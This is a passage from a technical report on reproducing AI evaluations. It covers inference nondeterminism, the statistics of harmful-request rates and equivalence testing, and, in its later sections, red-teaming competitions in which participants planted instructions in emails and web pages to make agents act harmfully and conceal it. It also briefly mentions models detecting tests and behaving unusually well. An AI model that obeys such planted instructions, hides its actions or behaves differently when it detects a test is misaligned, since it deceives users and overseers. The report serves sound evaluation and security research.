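With *d* = 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by 1.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.06 points. So in a refusal test, rounding errors will probably not change the outcome for requests that the model is almost certain to refuse, and the requests that flip between runs will mostly be borderline.

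Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding can have a substantial effect on the text when the temperature is above zero. This is true of any single answer, but rounding probably matters less for a rate measured over many requests. A shift in a token's probability from 50% to 51.5% is small compared with the randomness of sampling, and such shifts should largely cancel out unless most go in the same direction. The finding also implies that a tester may be able to estimate how sensitive a test is to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run, if the vendor provides them.

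Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with large ones. Both may be right, because the two teams varied different things, but testers can't yet assume that a particular batch size will give steadier results.

### Why long answers and agents vary more

If each token has a small chance *q* of changing, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

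1 − (1 − *q*)ᴸ.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of a difference in wording is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. When Cooper and colleagues estimated *q* from the gaps and shifts they had measured, the formula typically predicted about 1.5 times the rates they observed, which is close for such a simple model. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, so some difference in wording is almost certain.

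Short answers leave far less room for this, which probably explains why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got identical scores from GPT-5.1 on the same day. They used multiple-choice questions, set the temperature to zero and switched reasoning off, so the model needed to produce very little text.

For agents, one changed word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model at temperature zero on a task to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

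Across 60,000 such runs, each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature went through the full benchmark ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores were no steadier at temperature zero, where greedy decoding only delayed the point at which runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th at zero, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens.

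The average score also doesn't show how unreliable an agent can be on individual tasks. In another harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per try. Given five tries per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A third party that compares single runs task by task will therefore find many results that differ from the vendor's, even if the two totals match.

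Tools add variation that doesn't come from the model. A program may run slowly on a busy machine and hit its time limit, or list the same files in a different order. Live websites add even more variation, because search results may differ from one day to the next and pages may change or disappear. A third party that reruns a web-browsing test six months later is in effect giving the agent different tasks.

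A vendor can record the tools' replies and play them back, but this works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If it searches for something else, the recording won't contain a reply. A saved copy of the files and web pages is more useful because the agent can make different requests.

### What a tester can control

#### Open weights on the tester's own hardware

A third party that runs an open model itself can fix nearly everything, including the software version, GPU type, seed and batch size. It can also switch on a batch-invariant mode in vLLM, a popular program for running models. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, this mode makes outputs independent of batch size and request order, even above temperature zero if the tester fixes the seed. The developers have checked it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but still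 class it as beta and warn that it may be slower. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode in a rival program.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU or with a different software version. The third party should therefore use the vendor's type of GPU if it can. If it can't, the software that Cooper and colleagues developed might help. It fixes the order of most additions on any GPU. In their tests with three models and four benchmarks, only one answer differed between GPU types, and its final result was the same.

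A tester who forgets to fix the date in the system prompt may mistake the effect of a date change for a hardware difference. When a series of runs by Cooper and colleagues continued past midnight, the new date alone changed the text of up to 37.6% of answers.

#### The vendor's interface

An outsider who uses a vendor's API has no control over the server's load, chips or software, and vendors have been removing some of the remaining controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and the similar top-k setting, and some values cause an error. Users also can't switch off the model's reasoning. They can choose one of five effort levels, but the model determines how much it reasons on each request. A user reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's user forum, that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1.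 If a vendor tested such a model internally at temperature zero, its customers could not repeat the test at that setting.

OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a partial remedy. Users can set a seed, and each response includes a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI updates the model or the servers' configuration. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly" be identical. A third party who sees a changed fingerprint can tell that something is different, but not what.

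Without such tools, a third party can still measure the variation, though not remove it, by recording the time and settings of every request, keeping all the outputs, and repeating the test at busy and quiet hours.

#### The vendor's premises

An auditor at the vendor's offices could in principle get the same control as someone with open weights by asking for a server that handles no other traffic and has the same chips and software as in the original test. If the vendor logged which requests shared each batch, the auditor might even be able to recreate the original outputs exactly. This depends on the vendor's cooperation, since its software may have no batch-invariant mode and few vendors have a reason to log their batches.

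### What a vendor could disclose

Besides the temperature, reasoning effort and other settings that belong in any test record, a vendor could disclose several facts that would help an outsider match its set-up or judge how far the results might drift:

- the number format, such as BF16 or FP32
- the type and number of chips
- the name and version of the software that ran the model, and whether a batch-invariant mode was on
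- the batch size, or at least whether the test shared its servers with customers
- the seed, if there was one
- for agents, saved copies of the files and web pages they could reach
- the result of every repeated run, for each request separately

Some vendors may regard chip numbers and batch sizes as commercially sensitive because they give some indication of what the model costs to run. The repeated runs are probably the most useful item on the list. If the vendor had sent its 200 requests ten times and published all ten totals, a third party could see whether 14 answers was an unusual result without knowing about the vendor's chips.

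### Why identical outputs are usually the wrong target

The vendor's 6% is a claim about how often the model answers harmful requests, which customers will send to servers under varying loads. A test that gives the same 12 answers every time shows only one of the many results those customers could get. If that result happened to favor the vendor, fixing the seed and the batch would reproduce it on every run. Averaging over several runs gives a better estimate of the rate. Yuan and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks too, if the tester has the resources, and suggest FP32 for those who can only do a single greedy run.

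Outputs with different wording often get the same score. For example, a judge should accept both "Queens" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City. A third party that required a vendor's transcripts to match word for word would reject nearly every honest result from a reasoning model.

Exact repetition is still useful for checking whether a transcript is genuine. If an auditor can recreate a few of the vendor's 200 responses token for token, those responses very likely came unedited from the stated snapshot. A failed attempt would prove little unless the auditor had matched the vendor's chips, software and batches.

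## How many runs are needed, and when two results agree

A third party that repeats the vendor's test of 200 requests should not expect exactly 12 answers, so it needs a way to judge whether 9, 14 or 22 would fit the vendor's claim of 6%. The standard approach is to treat the 6% as an estimate of an underlying rate and calculate how far such estimates tend to be from the true rate. With only 200 requests, the error can be large enough that the two sides cannot tell whether their results agree.

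### The error in a single score

Suppose the vendor drew its 200 requests at random from all the harmful requests of this kind that people might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this assumption to AI tests in general. It gives the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ),

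where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of requests. For 12 answers in 200 it is 1.7 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side contains the true rate in about 95% of tests, so the 95% interval here runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. This simple interval is unreliable for rates close to 0 or 100%. Ortin recommends a corrected version, the Wilson interval, which runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. If the vendor's policy is to hold back any model that answers more than 10% of such requests, its own data do not quite rule that out.

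Now suppose an outsider draws a fresh sample of 200 requests of the same kind and the model answers 22, or 11%. The standard error of the difference combines the errors of the two results:

√(1.68² + 2.21²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 10.4. The true rates could be the same, or the outsider's could be ten points higher, so the data neither confirm nor refute the vendor's result. If each side had used 1,000 requests and found the same rates, the interval would run from 2.6 to 7.4, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

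### Variation between requests and between runs

The standard error above mixes two kinds of variation. Some requests are more likely than others to get an answer, so the result depends on which 200 the tester picked. The model can also respond differently to the same request from one run to the next.

Which kind of variation matters depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", the score on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score across all similar questions. Only variation between runs counts for benchmark accuracy, while variation between questions also counts for generalized accuracy and makes its interval wider. In their tests of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy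 but not in generalized accuracy.

If the tester sends each of *n* requests *K* times, the standard error for requests in general is

√( (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n* ),

where *B* is the variance between requests and *W* the average variance between runs of the same request. For the fixed list alone, *B* drops out. The within-task correlation, *B* / (*B* + *W*), measures how alike two runs of one request are. It is 1 if the model always treats a given request the same way, and 0 if every request has the same chance of an answer.

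The table gives the standard errors for a 6% rate and a within-task correlation of 0.5, in percentage points.

| Test | For these requests only | For all requests of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, once each | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 200 requests, 5 times each | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 requests, a very large number of times | close to 0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 requests, once each | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The vendor's single tries can't show the correlation, but two runs would be enough for a rough estimate.

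Readers can't infer the correlation from the average score either. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%: word problems about simple tables, and logical statements to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between runs of the same problem than on the logic tasks, but more from one problem to another. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic tasks, and extra questions for the table problems.

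Some published error bars leave out the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises running a benchmark several times and reporting only the spread of the scores. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, so that the scores show no spread, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the models' order.

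### Why repeats do not replace requests

A vendor might send its 200 requests five times each and describe the result as a test with 1,000 runs. With a within-task correlation *r*, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

*nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*).

If 1,000 runs consist of five repeats on each of 200 test items, and repeats of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 333 independent runs. Using 1,000 in the formula for the standard error would give 0.75 points instead of 1.3. Each additional repeat adds less information, and even an unlimited number of repeats on the same 200 items could not carry more information than 400 independent runs.

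The first few repeats are still worth having. Miller gives the example of a test where the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Lowering the temperature to avoid repeat runs can backfire. In Miller's true-or-false example, at a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. At a temperature of 0, it gets each question always right or always wrong. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, which repeats cannot reduce.

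Requests can also resemble one another. If the vendor wrote 40 basic requests and worded each in five ways, its 200 requests would provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, assuming the same correlation of 0.5, and the standard error would rise to 2.9 points. Miller calculated the effect for real tests by treating related questions as a cluster. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but 588 passages, and the standard error of a model's score tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, it almost doubled. On another reading test it rose by only a tenth, so a tester has to calculate the effect for each test.

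### Comparing results on the same requests

An outsider who has the vendor's own 200 requests can compare the two results request by request. Suppose the totals are again 12 and 22. The model answered eight requests in both tests, four only in the vendor's and 14 only in the outsider's. The standard error of the difference is now

√( (*d* − *D*²) / *n* ),

where *d* is the share of requests with different outcomes, here 18 in 200 or 9%, and *D* is the 5-point difference. This gives 2.1 points and a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1. The interval no longer includes zero, although the totals are the same as before.

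Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It is more precise because a request that is easy to refuse in one test is usually easy to refuse in the other, so much of the variation between requests cancels out. The mix of requests also can't explain the gap, so the outsider should look for differences in the snapshot, the safeguards, the harness or the judge.

Wang shows how much pairing can improve precision on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, comparing single runs without pairing can establish only a difference of 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the variation between questions, so much of what remains is variation between runs, which repeats reduce. Repeats therefore improve precision more in a rerun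 than in a replication with new requests.

Comparing results question by question also reveals disagreements that total scores don't show. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves, using public records of 1,707 pairs of test results. In 145 pairs the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on almost 18% of the problems one was right and the other wrong.

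None of this is possible if the vendor publishes only a total such as "12 of 200". The outsider needs the outcome of each request, which the vendor can provide by adding one column to a file it already has. The outsider also has to know which request each row refers to.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

The comparison on fresh requests found no statistically significant difference, since its interval included zero. That does not by itself confirm the vendor's result, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference. An outsider who sent only 20 requests and got three answers would have measured 15%, two and a half times the vendor's rate, and the difference still would not be significant. If the absence of a significant difference counted as agreement, a vendor could make agreement more likely by paying for a smaller test.

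An equivalence test requires evidence that two results agree. Before testing, the third party sets a margin, the largest difference it will ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that its rate exceeds the vendor's by the margin or more, and one to rule out that its rate is lower by that much. In practice, the results agree if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

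The margin for agreement should depend on the decision the result will inform. If a buyer would reject a model that answered more than 10% of harmful requests, a 3-point margin around 6% is reasonable, because 9% would still be acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice defines reproducibility as requiring "consistent" results but gives no margin, so vendors and evaluators have to choose one.

Showing agreement takes far more data than most people expect. With fresh requests on each side, equal true rates and a margin *m*, the number of requests per side is

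*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*².

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring agreement to 5%. The 1.282 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will show agreement in 80% of cases where the true rates are equal. For a rate near 8% and a margin of 3 points, each side needs about 1,400 independent requests. A 5-point margin needs about 500, and a 2-point margin more than 3,100.

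With 200 requests per side, two results can match exactly and still not show agreement within the 3-point margin. If the outsider also got exactly 12 answers, the 90% interval for the difference would be 3.9 points either way. The outsider can't fix this alone by sending more requests, because the vendor's 200 already contribute 2.8 points of error, almost as much as the margin allows.

There are cheaper options:

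- Both sides can use the same requests. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, this halves the requirement to about 700 runs each, and repeats count in full if the two set-ups really are the same. Sending the 200 requests four times on each side would be enough, but the vendor would have to repeat its test too.
- An outsider who only wants to rule out a rate well above the vendor's can do one of the two one-sided tests, with about 1,010 fresh requests per side.
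- A buyer who only needs to know that the rate is below 9% can ignore the vendor's data. If the true rate is 6%, a sample of about 500 requests has an 80% chance of showing it.

Singh's tables give sample sizes for paired tests on 11 common benchmarks, but those sizes need to be about 40% larger to reach the stated 80% power. The formula behind the tables uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.282. The 0.84 is correct for a one-sided test, but an equivalence test can fail on either side, so the listed sizes give 60% power.

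Conversely, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compares models' scores in the two languages, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. The paired test found a difference for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

Vendors and researchers rarely set a margin. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question outputs for the tasks in the claim. Five gave too little information to work out whether the test was large enough. Many of these claims may well be true, but the evidence offered isn't enough to tell.

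### Errors that more requests do not reduce

A standard error covers only the variation that the tester sampled. A judge that mistakes refusals for answers will do so at the same rate in 10,000 requests as in 200. In a small experiment on one model, Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the model's text, and the score on a set of maths problems rose from 23% to 57%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. Sarkar, who cites the same study, attributes the shortfall to variation from judges and prompt wording.

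Choices in the analysis can also change a result. Sarkar's self-audit tested how much of his consistency ranking of eight models would stay the same with different prompts. Using a technique called a bootstrap, he drew 10,000 random samples from his original prompts, allowing repeats within a sample, and ranked the models again on each one.

Only the bottom of the ranking was stable, so the data were enough to identify the worst model but not the best. The last model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in 68%, and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27 to 48%. The model in first place also had results for only three prompts, compared with 22 for the model in second.

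The rule for merging repeated measurements also changed the study's main result. The share of model-prompt pairs that gave the same structure every time was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other. Sarkar also withdrew a finding that two companies' models were inaccessible, because his own software had timed out on responses that took longer than 60 seconds. Of the seven claims and assumptions he audited, only the claim that the model ranked last was the least consistent remained strongly supported.

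This was one small study of an unusual task, so it doesn't show how often published rankings would fail the same audit. But its design is common, with a few dozen prompts, a handful of models and a table sorted by average score. Eight models make 28 pairs to compare, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two differences would look significant on average even if all eight models were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model ranks above another need both paired comparisons on the same questions and a correction for the number of comparisons.

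### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance now covers most of the statistics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to run several trials per question, to calculate in advance how many questions they need where possible, and to report standard errors or intervals. It also calls preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plan before they start, best practice. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding when a third party has reproduced a vendor's score.

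In a NIST publication, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are reporting and what assumptions they make. They also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. This method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but relies on more assumptions about the data. Testers who prefer simpler methods can use free software such as *evalci* (2026), which calculates paired and clustered intervals from the output of common testing tools.

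### A procedure for the third party

1. Decide whether the claim is about these 200 requests or about harmful requests of this kind. A rerun can settle the first, while the second needs fresh requests.
2. Set the margin and write down the decision it comes from.
3. Set the sample. A small pilot, on requests that the final test will not use, gives a rough idea of the rate and the within-task correlation. If the required number is unaffordable, widen the margin and say so, or plan to report an interval without a verdict.
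4. Fix the analysis, including whether the comparison is paired, which requests form clusters, how to score blanks and errors, and when to stop. The wording has to be exact. Singh registered a plan in advance, but misread one clause of it and for ten days reported that four tests were too small, when the correct count was one.
5. Date the plan and give a copy to someone else, ideally the vendor, so that neither side can change the terms later.
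6. Run the set-up twice and compare it with itself. If the analysis finds a clear difference between two runs of the same test, something is wrong with the tools or the formula.
7. Run the full test without stopping early because the result looks good or bad.
8. Report the difference, its interval and the outcome for each request. If the 90% interval lies inside the margin, the results agree. If it lies entirely outside, they disagree by more than the margin. If it crosses the edge of the margin, the test has not settled the question, even if it shows that some difference exists.

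## Reproducing red-teaming results

The statistics for a fixed list of requests do not carry over easily to red teaming, because red-teamers read each answer before deciding what to try next. Suppose the vendor of the 6% model also gives a team of five people two weeks to make the model answer harmful requests. The vendor could then report that the team found a working attack, that a certain share of its attacks worked, or that it found nothing. An outsider needs different materials to check each of these results, and a failed check means something different in each case.

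### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, has run several public red-teaming competitions with government backing. In one, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and roughly 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

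*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. Participants planted instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not target a particular company. The organizers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without written reasoning.

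Participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and several of the companies with models in it helped design the scenarios. The random names make it less likely that this involvement favored any company, but few outsiders can check, because only the British and American government institutes received the full data. The American institute, CAISI, also helped with the method of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

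The competition now runs in repeated rounds, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. The organizers planned new scenarios for each round, so a rate from a later round cannot confirm or refute a rate from an earlier round.

### When the team reports one failure

To check a single successful attack, an outsider needs its exact text, the conversation before it, the model snapshot, the system prompt, the tools, the safeguards and the settings. The outsider also needs the model's response and the red team's reason for counting it as a failure.

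An outsider trying to reproduce an attack needs to send it more than once. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models they had originally beaten. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but many were unreliable even on their original target. If an attack works half the time, five tries will all fail only 3% of the time. If it works one time in ten, the outsider needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed.

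Luck also affects which attacks end up in the report. If a team makes 1,000 attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. An outsider who sends those ten again, once each, has a 90% chance of seeing no success, even though the team reported honestly. The vendor should therefore say how many tries each attack took.

If the attack keeps failing, the vendor may have fixed the weakness, tightened a filter or left out part of the set-up. The team may also have misjudged the original response, which the outsider can check from the transcript. A failed reproduction doesn't by itself show that the attack never worked.

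A confirmed failure is strong evidence that the model can misbehave in this way, but weak evidence of how often it does. Under the formulas in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, one failure in 520 independent prompts is almost seven times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would usually fail about five times.

### When the team reports a success rate

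An attack success rate depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each request. How much the rate rises with more attempts depends on whether the model's failures are spread over all requests or confined to a few. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If attempts instead always succeed on the same 1% of requests and never on the others, the rate stays at 1%.

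The agents in the 2025 competition were closer to the first case. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, a single query made the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models.

The number of tries also changes which settings matter. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models, 49 times at each of 49 settings. For the smaller model, the single-try success rate stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. To reproduce a best-of-many rate, a third party therefore has to match the temperature closely, even if the single-try rate hardly depends on it.

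A success rate from many tries also needs a baseline. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 undisguised requests 50 times each and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success may have come from repetition.

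#### Different denominators

One competition can produce several success rates. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of their attempts, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and the rest count as failures. Dividing by the judged attempts would give 12.8%. For individual models, the choice of measure matters even more:

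| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios broken at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Share of the collected attacks that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

Opus 4.5 looks better on every measure, but it is about 17 times better on the first and only three times better on the second.

Vendors' own reports can be just as ambiguous. Kaur, who works at a security company, discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt. The rate per prompt was 1.2%, but the rate per response could be from 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful. Across nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact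 numerator and an exact denominator.

#### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. The two tests should therefore draw on the same kinds of harmful goals, define success in the same way, give attackers the same resources and information, and combine repeated tries by the same rule. Comparing rates that combine tries by different rules, they argue, is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

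Rates within one competition come fairly close to meeting these conditions. In the later competition, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the scenarios and judges were mostly the same. But three models could not process images, so they were not tested on the eight scenarios that needed them, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves. Comparing one of these rates with a figure from a vendor's own red team would be much less reliable, because almost every condition could differ.

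A third party whose rate differs from the vendor's should first compare budgets, denominators and attackers. If these match and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, the vendor's figure is in doubt.

### When the team finds nothing

Zero successes do not mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts is

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. If the vendor's model had refused all 200 requests in the fixed test, the limit would be about 1.5%.

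Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. According to Kaur, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without failing, and the test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, it would need almost 300,000 prompts. Kaur argues that for very rare and catastrophic failures, vendors should stop building larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

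These limits hold only if the attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker builds each attempt on the last, so all 300 may fail for the same reason if the attacker has the wrong idea. In Kaur's view, a hundred such messages from one expert amount to one trial. In 24 of the competition's 37 scored scenarios, nobody broke Opus 4.5. It faced about 320 attempts per scenario on average, which would suggest a limit of about 1% in each if the attempts were independent. But the participants adapted as they went and chose their own scenarios, so the real limit could be considerably higher.

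For a whole campaign, the team's chance of breaking a weak model is more useful to know. Suppose a team breaks a badly protected model 90% of the time and a well-protected one 10% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is well protected become nine times higher, because the chance of finding nothing is 90% for a well-protected model and 10% for a badly protected one. If the team breaks even well-protected models 85% of the time, the odds improve by a factor of only 1.5 (15% divided by 10%).

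A vendor can estimate the first of these chances by giving the team a model with a known weakness, as a control. If the team can't break that model, its failure to break the real one means little. CSET similarly suggests including an unguarded version of the model in every test of safeguards. Kaur says almost no laboratory reports how its red team did on such a control. The control can overstate the team's ability if the real model detects the test and behaves unusually well.

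To check a report that a red team found nothing, an outsider needs the number of separate campaigns and attempts, the hours spent, the areas covered, the result on the control and the full transcripts, since the judge may have missed a success. If a new team then breaks the model, the claim that the model has no such weakness is false, but the claim that five people found nothing in two weeks could still be true.

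### Who the attackers are

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the outcome of a large red-teaming exercise. They also identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of the families each came entirely from one person. If those four people had not taken part, the published rates might have been noticeably lower.

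The length of a competition also matters. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes grew faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an approach that worked and then reused it. A shorter competition might have missed this faster growth.

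Participants could also read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. This knowledge helps attackers, and real ones often lack it, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But participants got only one turn with the agent, so the rates do not measure what an attacker could do in a longer exchange.

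Whether attackers can adapt to the target model matters most for reproduction. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 model worked when replayed on Opus 4.5, but people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A third party that tests a model with attacks collected on a weaker one could therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is secure. CAISI likewise says that security tests in general have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

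Replaying old attacks can also make a model look safer over time. After the competition, each participating vendor received the attacks that had worked on its models. A vendor that trains a model to resist those attacks will get a lower attack success rate on a replay, but new attacks may work as well as before.

A vendor that publishes a red-teaming result should report how many attackers it used, how experienced they were, how many hours they worked, what they were paid, what they knew about the defenses, and whether they could adjust their attacks after seeing the responses. It can report all of this without revealing an attack.

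### Who decides that an attack worked

A program can sometimes act as the judge. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the specified action. A third party that runs the same code on the same transcripts will get the same verdicts.

Judging text is harder and needs written criteria. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges, used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance and counted partial compliance (level 3) and above as harmful. People rated whether the model was willing to help, regardless of how good the help was, so instructions that would never work still counted as harmful. Counting only usable instructions as harmful would give a lower rate for the same responses.

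#### Agreement between people

The researchers reviewed 90 labels from the raters they had hired and agreed with 95% of them on whether a response was harmful. This is a good result, but simple agreement can mislead when few responses are harmful. In the vendor's 6% test, a lazy rater who marked every response as a refusal would agree with a careful rater 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

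κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lazy rater scores 0.

#### Errors of model judges

Most large tests use models as judges because human labeling is slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four model judges with 6,642 human labels on four open models' responses to several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

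These figures probably understate how accurate model judges are on ordinary tests. People labeled only responses that another model judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. On the vendor's 200 responses, a model judge would almost certainly be right far more than half the time. The study is more informative about the 12 responses that the judge flagged, some of which may be false alarms.

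The table applies the earlier formula for the reported rate, assuming that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers.

| True rate | 1% false alarms | 3% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 27.7% | 29.1% | 30.5% |

If a judge has a 5% false-alarm rate, a model that answers only 1% of harmful requests would appear to answer about 6%, the same as the vendor's figure. If the model actually answers 30%, the same judge's estimate is almost exactly right because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

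Judge errors inflate measured attack success more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successful attacks and its errors are independent, a model that always refuses will still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 tries each. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that tries each request up to 10,000 times had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

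#### Correcting the rate

If people have checked some of the judge's verdicts, a tester can estimate the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978:

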